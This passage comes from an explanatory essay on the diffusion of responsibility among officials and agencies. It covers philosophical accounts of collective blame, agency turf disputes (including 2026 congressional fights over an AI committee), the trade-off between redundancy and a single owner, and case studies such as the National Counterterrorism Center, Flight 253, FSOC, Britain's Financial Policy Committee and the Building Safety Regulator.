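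The forecaster's excuse of ignorance is better. But Thompson accepts ignorance only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and officeholders have a duty to find some things out. A critic also does not have to prove that a manager foresaw the exact mistake, if mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who sends a warning to three offices and asks none of them to act should expect each to leave it to the others.

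This reply depends on somebody having a duty to find out. If nobody had told the forecaster to learn what stood in the path of a flood, it would be hard to call her negligent. Her superiors may have been negligent in not giving anyone that task, but they could say that nobody had told them to assign it. The reply is therefore much stronger against an office that owns a danger than against people who each held one piece of information about a danger nobody owned.

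The fire inspector's excuse is the weakest. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked all their choices. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship but still decides which to do. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible only if they had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute to the harm, even if it might not have prevented it. They would excuse a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking his life, but the inspector could have phoned the warehouse.

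According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, student notes that may be unreliable, Thompson accepted "It's not my job" as an excuse only from officials whose jobs were far removed from the causes of the harm. The inspector's job was not far removed, since he knew about both the carbide and the flood.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that every official may have a good excuse. The planner and the inspector were both partly responsible for the explosion, even if the forecaster was not. Everyone could still have a good excuse, but an investigator should examine each one before concluding that nobody was responsible.

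The three offices may be at fault as a group, even though they had no common leadership or plan. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people is not a separate entity that can itself be responsible. Van de Poel and his co-authors reply that a loose collection may still be at fault if its members could reasonably have been expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. It seems reasonable to have expected this of offices that received the same warning and had a week to talk.

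### Scattered responsibility

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls it "too quick" to claim that individual responsibility disappears in such cases. Braham and van Hees later distinguished a void, where nobody is responsible for some feature of an outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features. The failure to find Mihdhar looks more like fragmentation. Dave was partly responsible for the FBI agents' ignorance in June 2001, and Jane for the slow start to the search in August, but neither was responsible for everything that went wrong.

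Braham and van Hees also proved that shared decisions cannot avoid both problems. If a procedure never leaves a void and always makes everyone who is responsible answerable for exactly the same features of the outcome, it must have a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. They think it is better to accept some fragmentation than to allow voids or appoint a dictator. The owner of a warning would not be a dictator in this sense, because other agencies would still run their own operations. So responsibility would still be fragmented after a government appointed an owner.

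But voids do exist. Braham and van Hees imagine two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each place was equally likely, so neither friend could have chosen better and neither is responsible for the failure to meet. Braham and van Hees argue that voids are unlikely in committees but concede that their arguments are "not very convincing" elsewhere. Their concession matters here because warnings often get lost between agencies rather than in a committee. Still, two officials who are each waiting for the other to act can usually call each other, which the friends apparently could not do.

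Thompson sees another problem that fragmentation does not solve. Even after investigators have blamed everyone as much as they fairly can, the total blame may seem far too small for thousands of deaths or a worldwide financial crisis. People who feel this may demand a bigger culprit even if none exists.

### When a majority believes the warning and votes not to act

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how a group can reach a position that none of its members holds. Suppose three officials have to decide whether to act on a warning. They agree that they should act only if the threat is credible and their body has the authority to deal with it:

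| Official | Is the threat credible? | Does the body have authority? | Should it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three officials vote directly on whether to act, they do nothing, by two votes to one. If they vote separately on whether the threat is real and whether the body has authority, and follow the results, they act, because a majority says yes to each question. The two methods give opposite results even though each official's views are consistent.

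The case also complicates the rough test for telling a refused warning from an ownerless one. B believed the warning but thought it belonged to somebody else. C accepted that acting on it was the body's job but did not believe it. An outsider who read only the majority's answers would conclude that the body had believed the warning, accepted it as its own and refused to act, although no single official had done all three.

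There is no void here, because B and C could have voted to act. Whether they deserve blame depends on how carefully they reached their views. A void is easier to imagine if the officials must also answer a third question, such as whether acting would do any good. Suppose that each official says no to a different question, and that the body acts whenever majorities say yes to all three. It will act even though all three officials think it should not. If the action turns out to be a serious mistake, there may be no official who is responsible for it, as Pettit argued of a similar case.

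As Duijf and Van De Putte explain, Braham and van Hees replied that each member could have voted no to every question, even when they privately thought the answer was yes. On this view, all three are responsible for the mistake. Expecting members to vote against their own judgment may be reasonable for a hiring committee, but it is a bad rule for officials who assess threats. An official who tries to prevent a response by saying that a credible threat is not credible has misled everyone who later relies on that assessment.

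Duijf and Van De Putte also showed that some other voting procedures can produce voids even if members can vote dishonestly. A procedure is safe if a yes to any given question always pushes the outcome in the same direction, because a member who wants to prevent the decision then knows how to vote. But suppose a body acts if the answer to every question is yes, drops the matter if every answer is no, and otherwise postpones its decision. One more yes can make postponement more or less likely, depending on the other votes. A member who wants to avoid delay may not know which way to vote, so possibly nobody is responsible for the delay.

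Someone chose the voting rule, or at least left it in place. Thompson calls responsibility for how an organisation works "design responsibility". He would appoint particular people to watch for defects in an organisation's structure and either correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this, "we will know whom to blame", even when many other people contributed to the harm. He admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands, and that somebody may then have to watch the people appointed.

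### How expected blame changes behaviour

Officials can predict much of this, and it affects what they do before anything goes wrong. Duijf and Van De Putte quote Kent Weaver's 1986 claim that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. The same is probably true of many officials who receive warnings.

An invented example shows why sharing blame can be dangerous. An official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster. She would lose 100 points if she took all the blame for it, and 2 points in time and goodwill if she pressed her superiors to prevent it. If she would take all the blame, she loses 10 points on average by staying silent, so she speaks up. If ten officials would share the blame equally, she loses only 1 point on average by staying silent, so she is better off saying nothing. She may stay silent even if she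 is certain that nobody else will act, whereas people in Diekmann's game stay silent partly because somebody else may.

Now suppose she can forward the warning to a long list of colleagues, at a loss of a tenth of a point. If the disaster happens, the email will prove that she passed the warning on, and cut her share of the blame from 10 points to 2. Her expected loss from blame falls from 1 point to 0.2, so she gains by sending the email even if it does nothing to prevent the disaster. Her colleagues then face the same choice and may forward the warning too. As it reaches more people, responsibility for dealing with it becomes more diffuse.

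Some officials may avoid learning about a danger so that they can later say they did not know. Thompson's rule that deliberate ignorance is no excuse should discourage this, but only if investigators can tell that the ignorance was deliberate.

Banning such emails would be a mistake, since written records later helped investigators of the Grenfell fire check what witnesses said. A better rule would make the sender responsible for a warning until someone else accepted it. Moral responsibility does not have to shrink when more people share it. Each of ten officials who knowingly ignored a danger may be as guilty as one who ignored it alone, but each may expect less damage to their career.

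Some people benefit from confused responsibility without having planned it. *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, an essay by Dan Davies, who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine*, argues that managers sometimes create this confusion to protect themselves, and that it sometimes arises because organisations make decisions on such a large scale.

### Nissenbaum on computers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six locations. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* summarises her argument, she feared that people would increasingly fail to step forward and answer for harm done with computers, sometimes because they were honestly puzzled about who was to blame and sometimes because they wanted to avoid it. She identified four barriers to accountability:

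- **Many hands:** so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to trace who caused a harm.
- **Bugs:** developers may treat errors as an unavoidable part of software, so that nobody seems to be at fault for them.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine as if it were morally responsible for what it did.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies keep their rights over software but use its terms of service to deny responsibility for harm.

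"Ownership" here means property in the software, so a company can own a program without being the owner of a warning about it.

These barriers can also weaken a warning before any harm occurs. A developer who thinks that all software has bugs may treat a report of a dangerous error as routine. A hospital that trusts its machine may dismiss a patient who says the machine burned her. A manufacturer also has less to lose by ignoring both the report and the patient if its terms of service protect it from liability.

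*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that the barriers to accountability have become harder to overcome with machine learning, where a system's behaviour depends on its training data. It recommends deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and in what circumstances. It also points out that developers must define how they expect a system to behave before they can test whether it does so reliably. A failure is then harder to dismiss as just another bug, although somebody still has to be responsible for acting on the test results.

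## Why do agencies guard their territory, and is overlap better than a single owner?

Government agencies fight for some tasks and avoid others, so a serious danger can go without an owner even when taking it on could bring a bigger budget. Political scientists use the word "turf" for the tasks, budget and authority that an organisation treats as its own and defends against others.

### Why agencies want some tasks and not others

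The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies usually care more about autonomy than about growth. An agency has autonomy if it has few rivals, few political constraints, and staff who agree on their main job. A new task can threaten that autonomy even if it brings in money.

Wilson turned the idea into advice for executives. They should look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to take over their agency's tasks, avoid work very different from its central mission, and be wary of joint ventures. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, guarded its powers fiercely but did not want it to investigate the drug trade, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents.

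An agency following the first piece of advice should want to take on a danger that falls between mandates, since nobody else is dealing with it. The other advice weighs against doing so, because the danger probably calls for unfamiliar work and cooperation with rivals. Success would also mean that nothing happens, so the agency may struggle to prove that it achieved anything.

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs compared an agency's responsibilities to territory. An agency alone decides policy in its heartland. It also dominates the fringe around the heartland, but others have some influence there. Further out, in no-man's-land, several agencies have influence and none dominates. Beyond that, other agencies dominate. In the invented town, inspecting the warehouse is in the fire service's heartland and forecasting water levels is in the river office's. Moving the carbide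 before a flood is in no-man's-land. An agency may resist even a small move by a rival there, because it cannot be sure where the rival will stop.

Cooperation also has ordinary drawbacks, which Eugene Bardach, a public policy scholar, examined in *Getting Agencies to Work Together* (1998). Staff spend time in meetings, managers lose some control over their priorities, and an agency may get the blame for a partner's mistake. Bardach also studied collaborations that worked, and thought skilful managers could often overcome these obstacles.

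### Keeping the information and refusing the job

An agency may withhold information about a threat and also avoid being put in charge of it. Both choices can protect its autonomy, even though they look inconsistent. Information gives an agency influence and takes little effort to keep, whereas sharing it may let a rival take the credit or discover a mistake. Taking charge of the threat would make the agency depend on other people's work and expose it to blame if they did it badly.

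Suppose the river office asks the fire service for a list of chemical stores. The fire service refuses because the list is confidential and thieves might use it. It also worries that the river office will start giving orders to warehouse owners. The mayor then suggests that the fire service take charge of flood protection at the estate, since it knows most about the chemicals. The fire service replies that it is not a flood agency. Either answer might be reasonable on its own, but together they leave a gap in which the fire service knows where the carbide is and has no duty to move it, while the river office can tell when the flood will come but not what the water will reach.

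The mayor could make the fire service choose between handing over the list and taking charge, but only if the mayor knew the list existed.

Agencies sometimes refuse to share information for reasons other than protecting their territory. The CIA's silence about Mihdhar's visa, for example, owed at least as much to habit and confusion about who had authority to speak as to rivalry. Secrecy also has a purpose, because every extra person who learns a secret could leak it.

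### The dispute over an AI committee in Congress

The US Congress has recently had a fairly public turf dispute over AI. Most of its detailed work takes place in committees, each with jurisdiction over particular subjects, and AI does not fit neatly under any one of them. When the Trump administration released a framework for AI policy in March 2026, the chairmen of the Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science committees all promised to act on it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). The Judiciary Committee also oversees the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

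Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had led a House task force on AI, wanted the House to create a select committee, a special panel for a particular subject. In Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025), he said existing committees resisted the idea and felt that he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away", an aim he denied.

House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. After Democrats won control of both chambers in November, the panel met the same objection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become Speaker in January 2027, had declined in October to rule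 the panel out.

The private lobbying that Semafor reported is hard to check, but Obernolte's complaint makes the report more believable. Republicans controlled the House when he spoke, and the later lobbying came from leaders preparing to serve under a Democratic majority. The resistance therefore seems to come more from leading a committee than from either party's views on AI.

Several senators wanted a new panel too. Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego filed a resolution to create one with the power to subpoena technology executives (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). On 19 November Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both candidates for leader of the new Senate majority, suggesting a select committee that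 "could complement the work of our other relevant committees".

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, who was about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates for Democratic leader, supported a joint committee because AI affected so many areas. On 1 December Senate Democrats chose the other candidate, Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position, as Lau and colleagues report.

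Cruz objected to more than Hickenlooper's letter proposed. But a committee that "complements" the existing ones can still take hearings, witnesses and publicity from them, and the letter left open who would write the bills. Committee leaders also have a reasonable argument on the merits, since they already have experienced staff and a new panel would be one more body to consult. Earlier working groups and new committees on AI had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, as Hindustan Times noted.

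House Democrats tried to avoid this conflict when they set up a party commission on AI. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation*, from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, lists the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees as ex officio co-chairs. This probably reassured the two committees, but it also gave their senior Democrats influence over a body that might one day recommend reducing the committees' role.

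These turf disputes are only part of the reason legislation has been delayed, and it is hard to tell how large a part. According to Faisal, The New York Times reported that turf battles and the slow pace of lawmaking were both holding back bipartisan efforts. Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a short Swedish summary of a Times report, quotes Van Hollen comparing the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a torrent. Lawmakers also disagreed about what to restrict and had little time in session before the elections.

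Congress decides which agencies have the mandate and money to deal with a dangerous AI system. If its committees cannot agree on who should write a law, the danger may go without an owner for longer.

In November, House members from both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to investigate AI malfunctions through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, and to report the causes to Congress. As an informal group, it cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the House floor. It therefore takes no power from the committees, but it can learn only what people choose to tell it.

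Committees can miss information for reasons other than rivalry between them. The House Intelligence Committee took no part in interviews that December with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about how advanced chips had reached China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, as saying that regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to question Nvidia's head. Himes blamed the committee's own chairman for keeping it out.

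### Landau's case for overlap

Several agencies with overlapping tasks may together be more reliable than the best of them alone. The political scientist Martin Landau argued this in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), borrowing from engineering, where designers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding spare ones. He therefore warned against merging agencies that fight over one subject or putting one of them in charge, as reformers often want to do.

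Suppose one body notices and deals with 80 per cent of dangers and misses the other 20 per cent. If three such bodies work independently, the chance that a danger gets past all of them is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Merging them into one such body to avoid duplication would make missed dangers 25 times as common.

Overlap may also give agencies less reason to hoard information, because an agency gains less by hiding something that another is likely to find. Downs thought overlap useful inside a single organisation for a similar reason. A director who hears about a subject from only one deputy cannot easily tell what he has left out, but she can if another deputy covers part of the same subject.

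Landau's calculation holds only if any one of the bodies can deal with the danger alone. Many cross-cutting risks require several agencies to act. If three agencies must each do their part, and each does so 80 per cent of the time, the response succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the time. Adding agencies makes it more likely that somebody will notice a danger, but it can make the response less likely to work when every agency must do its part.

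### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He developed his criticism of redundancy in an article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Backups may all fail for the same reason, and people may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. An organisation may take bigger risks because it trusts its backups.

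Agencies can share a weakness if they rely on the same test or believe the same theory. The space shuttle Challenger had a similar problem. Each joint of its booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that one could hold if the other failed, but on the morning of the shuttle's last launch, in January 1986, the cold had stiffened both. Likewise, no matter how many building control officers trusted the one misleading certificate for Kingspan's insulation, their checks were not independent.

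Suppose that 15 per cent of dangers are of a kind that none of the three bodies can recognise. Each body can still catch 80 per cent of all dangers, and together they will catch nearly all of the 85 per cent that they can recognise. But they will miss about 15 per cent, and adding more bodies of the same kind would not help.

Relaxation can remove the benefit altogether. If each of the three bodies catches only 40 per cent because it expects the others to be watching, the chance that all three miss a danger is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. This is slightly worse than having one attentive body:

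| Who is watching | Each body catches | All of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 80% | 20% |
| Three independent bodies | 80% | 0.8% |
| Three bodies with a shared blind spot | 80% | about 15% |
| Three independent bodies that relax | 40% | 21.6% |

In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes several overlapping safeguards that failed. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, thought they were Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm it. The wingman was unsure but did not say so, and the lead pilot took his reply as confirmation. The crew of a radar plane, whose job included keeping track of friendly aircraft, did not intervene.

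The percentages in the table are invented, so they are less useful than the point at which relaxed attention cancels the benefit of overlap. Three independent bodies do better than the single one as long as each catches more than about 41.5 per cent of dangers. With two bodies, each must catch more than about 55 per cent. Attention would therefore have to drop very far for Sagan's objection to make overlap worse than a single body, although a smaller drop would still waste much of the benefit.

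A drop of that size occurred in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, where students in the largest group were less than half as likely to report the emergency promptly as those who were alone. But the students had no assigned duty, and nobody was going to check on them afterwards. Professional inspectors who must each explain what they missed have more reason to stay alert.

Overlap also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent bodies raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless cases, at least one of them will do so in about 14 per cent. Someone who receives all three reports could wait until two bodies agree before acting. If each body catches 80 per cent of real dangers, this rule would miss about 10 per cent of dangers and raise false alarms in less than 1 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 20 per cent and 5 per cent for a single body. But someone has to collect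 the reports and apply the rule.

### Who should watch and who should decide

A single owner is probably best when the signs of danger are clear, most of the expertise is in one place and separate responses would interfere with each other. Two fire crews that send residents to different staircases may do more harm than one crew with an imperfect plan. The owner can still consult others, but people need to know whose instructions to follow.

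Having several owners makes sense when any one of them could deal with the danger alone and duplicating the work costs little. For example, two laboratories could test the same cladding panel, and either could have it taken off the market. They should use different methods and not see each other's results until they have finished. Each should also answer separately for what it misses, because otherwise each may leave the checking to the other, as the organisations at Grenfell did.

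Most cross-cutting risks need many observers and one decider, because the signs are scattered but the response has to be coordinated. Luxembourg already had many of the observers in 2021, such as the agricultural service's weather stations. A decider would have needed the right to see their readings and a duty to respond to them. In Congress, a select committee that could only hold hearings would add an observer without settling which committee should write the law.

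When several observers report to one decider, the outcome depends heavily on the decider. If three independent observers each notice 80 per cent of dangers, 99.2 per cent of dangers reach the decider. If the decider responds correctly to nine out of ten of those, about 89 per cent of all dangers get a correct response. Perfect observers would raise this only to 90 per cent, so money spent on more observers would be mostly wasted.

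Giving observers a way to appeal would be better. If a higher authority acted on half of the warnings that the decider wrongly dismissed, the share of warnings that get a correct response would rise to about 94 per cent. The coroner who investigated the Lakanal House fire had no way to appeal, because she could only require the minister to reply. But an appeal body is also a form of redundancy, so a decider who expects it to correct mistakes may take less care. Agencies that dislike a decision may also use appeals to reopen a fight over territory.

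## What happened when governments appointed an owner?

After the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis, the Grenfell fire and the Covid pandemic, governments created new bodies to deal with such dangers or gave existing ones more responsibility. Most of these bodies could collect information from others, but few could tell another agency what to do. Britain's Financial Policy Committee comes closest to meeting all five conditions of the ownership test, but it still failed to deal with a danger at the edge of its powers.

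### The National Counterterrorism Center

In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the American intelligence agencies. It placed the National Counterterrorism Center, which President Bush had set up that August, inside the Director's office. As the Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* explains, the centre had access to every intelligence agency's databases, and the law made it the government's main organisation for analysing terrorism, except for purely domestic terrorism. It also drew up plans that assigned tasks to each agency, and a 2006 plan reportedly contained more than 500 tasks. The head of the centre reported directly to the president on these plans, so he had a way to bring up obstacles.

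But the law barred the centre from directing operations, and the centre could not make agencies carry out its plans. It had more than 500 staff, about 60 per cent of them on loan from other agencies. Brian Reinwald, an army colonel, argued in 2007 that the staff on loan stayed loyal to their own agencies and that the centre was too keen to avoid conflict.

The Director of National Intelligence had similar limits. He oversaw the main intelligence budget and set priorities for collecting intelligence, but the agencies still ran their own operations. Dennis Blair, the third Director, unsuccessfully challenged the CIA over who should choose the top American intelligence official in each foreign country. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) argues that the office lost much of its standing in Washington as a result.

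### The bomber on Flight 253

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit. The bomb caught fire but did not bring down the plane. His father had already met American officials in Nigeria, and embassy staff had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Officials at CIA headquarters and in the centre's watchlisting office decided they had too little evidence. The watchlisting office did not look for more, because it normally processed only what other people sent.

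The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) listed 14 points of failure. For example, the CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attempt, and an FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her computer account was misconfigured. The State Department could have revoked Abdulmutallab's visa on its own authority, but the official who looked for the visa did not find it.

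The committee also found that "no one agency saw itself as being responsible" for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat, even though Congress had given the centre the main role. The centre told the committee that no organisation had sole responsibility for connecting the information, or for failing to connect it. Two Republican senators, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, replied that this was essentially the problem the 9/11 Commission had found. They pointed out that the centre's daily reports tracked only the most serious threats, and that no single office there examined the rest.

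The centre thought counterterrorism should be a team effort. The two senators agreed that overlapping work was a useful check, but they wanted one agency to have final responsibility. The case supports the senators, because the CIA and the centre both had access to all the relevant reports and neither connected them. Analysts at both were watching for attacks in Yemen, where the al-Qaeda branch behind the plot was based, and paid too little attention to a possible attack on the United States, so having two sets of analysts gave little extra protection.

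But a clearer sense of responsibility might not have been enough. Analysts had to search several databases separately and often relied on memory to link reports. Intelligence officials also told the committee that the relevant reports were among thousands of others, and the committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. In 2010 the centre set up a group to pursue minor leads, which it could have done earlier because it did not need a new law.

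### Cuts to the intelligence office

The Director's office had about 2,000 staff when President Trump returned to power in January 2025. That August, CBS News reported plans to cut it to about 1,300. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, called the office "bloated and inefficient". It lost about 200 more people between 1 June and late July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026), leaving it at little more than half its January 2025 size. Most of the 200 were on loan and went back to their own agencies. The cuts also greatly reduced the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies.

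Officials said in July that the cuts had not significantly affected the counterterrorism centre, although Curlee and Feinberg cite a report that Bill Pulte, the acting Director in the summer of 2026, had ordered a list of about 300 people there for possible dismissal. According to an earlier article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the centre was the office's largest component and had once had more than 1,000 staff. Its director, Joe Kent, had resigned in March over the war with Iran (Los Angeles Times, *Top counterterrorism official Kent resigns over Trump's Iran war*, 2026).

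Jay Clayton became Director on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relaying a New York Times report, said he wanted to return to the office's traditional work of coordinating the agencies. By November he was asking some of the people on loan to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). He also chaired the White House task force on AI and was acting national cyber director, as reported in MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

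People disagreed about how useful the office had been, so it is hard to say how much the cuts weakened it. Curlee and Feinberg call its impact "at best, modest", although they strongly oppose what the administration did with it. Curlee, who had recently resigned from the CIA, was hardly neutral, but even some former intelligence officials thought the office had grown far beyond what Congress intended. A smaller office could still do its job if it kept the people who spot connections between agencies, which is why the losses at the National Intelligence Council are worrying.

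### The American Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators are members. A research office in the Treasury collects data for it. The council's strongest power is to designate a nonbank firm as "systemically important", which places the firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). If the council had existed in 2007, it could have used this power to give AIG a much stronger supervisor.

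For most other dangers, the council can only recommend action to the responsible regulator. Designation requires votes from two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary. Most members run agencies with their own jurisdictions, so the council may be slow to criticise one of them.

The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added two more insurers, Prudential later that year and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation. She ruled that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble. She also faulted it for refusing to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

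The ruling left the council's power to designate firms in place but made it harder to use. The council would now have to estimate how likely a firm was to fail and weigh this against costs that the firm could calculate much more easily. This requirement is a sensible safeguard against careless regulation, but it is hard to meet for a body whose job is to act before trouble is obvious.

GE Capital sold most of its business and left the list in 2016. AIG, with about half its pre-crisis assets, left in 2017, and Prudential left in 2018. GE Capital's release could count as a success, because designation gave the company a reason to become smaller and safer. The decision to release AIG was less clear-cut, and three council members voted against it.

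### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve already clearly owned warnings about the bank, because it supervised the bank and had the power to make it change. The Fed's review, published that April, found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Congress had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and the Fed had then relaxed its own requirements.

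So the failure is weak evidence on whether the council should have more power to designate firms, but it does show a weakness in the council's wider role. The council was supposed to watch for threats to the system, but it could not order the Fed to be stricter with a bank, and it had little practical reason to treat the bank as its own problem. When the bank failed, the Treasury Secretary, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation decided to protect all its depositors.

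### A higher bar for designation

By March 2026 the council had gone more than a decade without designating a firm, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. That month it voted unanimously to propose guidance that would bring back much of the approach it had adopted in 2019 and dropped in 2023. The law firm Debevoise concluded in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

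In the Treasury Department's announcement, Secretary Scott Bessent said the council should look first at risky activities rather than individual firms. This has some advantages, because if many small funds make the same dangerous bet, supervising the largest one will not remove the danger, and the business may move to its competitors.

But the council cannot regulate an activity itself. It has to persuade a regulator to act, and there may be none with the authority, as with credit default swaps before 2008. An activity-based approach would therefore work best if the council could also assign new activities to a regulator, a power only Congress has.

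### The British Financial Policy Committee

Britain gave its committee more power. Parliament set up the Financial Policy Committee within the Bank of England in 2013. In certain areas it can direct the two main financial regulators, and they must comply. For example, it can direct them to limit risky mortgage lending or to require banks to hold more capital relative to their loans. It also sets an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. Outside these areas it can make recommendations, and the regulators must follow them or explain why they haven't.

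The committee publishes a record of its decisions, and MPs question its members about them. The Treasury and Parliament decide which powers of direction it has, but it can ask for more. The heads of both regulators sit on the committee, so they help make the decisions they later have to carry out.

In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, the committee cut the extra layer of capital from 1 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets to zero so that banks could keep lending. They did, but the government was also guaranteeing many business loans, so it is hard to know how much the committee's cut helped.

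A crisis in September 2022 exposed the limits of its powers. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their holdings of British government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply, the funds had to put up cash as security. They sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

The committee had drawn attention to this danger in 2018, but it had no power to direct the Pensions Regulator, whose job was to protect pension savers and not the financial system. Many of the investment funds involved were also based in Ireland and Luxembourg. After the crisis, the committee recommended minimum standards for the funds and said the Pensions Regulator should have to consider financial stability. The gap was much like the one around AIG, although the committee had noticed the danger and was well placed to ask for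 a remedy.

The committee has also loosened some of its requirements. In December 2025 it lowered its estimate of the capital British banks need by one percentage point, to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It can still use its powers of direction to raise requirements again without first showing that a particular firm is dangerous.

### The Building Safety Regulator

Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator through the Building Safety Act 2022. In October 2023 the regulator took over building control for high-rise residential buildings in England, broadly those at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Developers of these buildings can no longer choose who checks their work. They must get the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. The regulator can demand evidence, refuse approval and prosecute people who break the rules.

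These powers address much of what went wrong at Grenfell, where each organisation relied on another to check the cladding. But the regulator is responsible for only part of the system. A separate office oversees construction products, local authorities handle most lower buildings, and fire services have their own duties. The regulator started with too few engineers and other specialists to examine all the applications.

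The Building Safety Regulator was supposed to decide on plans for new high-rise buildings within 12 weeks. By 2025 many applications were taking two or three times as long, and some took most of a year. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee called the delays unacceptable. The regulator also had to approve repairs to existing buildings, and the committee warned that slow decisions were keeping residents in unsafe homes for longer.

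The regulator argued that developers often sent applications that did not show how a building would meet the rules. If so, some of the delay came from the kind of checking that nobody did properly at Grenfell, and a rejected design may mean that the system is working. But this does not excuse long delays for good applications, and a building with dangerous cladding stays dangerous while its owner waits for permission to remove it.

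In January 2026, the government moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety agency. It became a separate body under the housing ministry, chaired by Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade. Ministers called this a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell Inquiry had recommended.

The government accepted most of that recommendation in February 2025 and published more detailed plans in December. It did not want the new regulator to test and certify products itself, because the regulator would then have to judge its own work. This objection is reasonable, but it means some responsibilities will remain divided even if the reform goes ahead. The full change needs new legislation.

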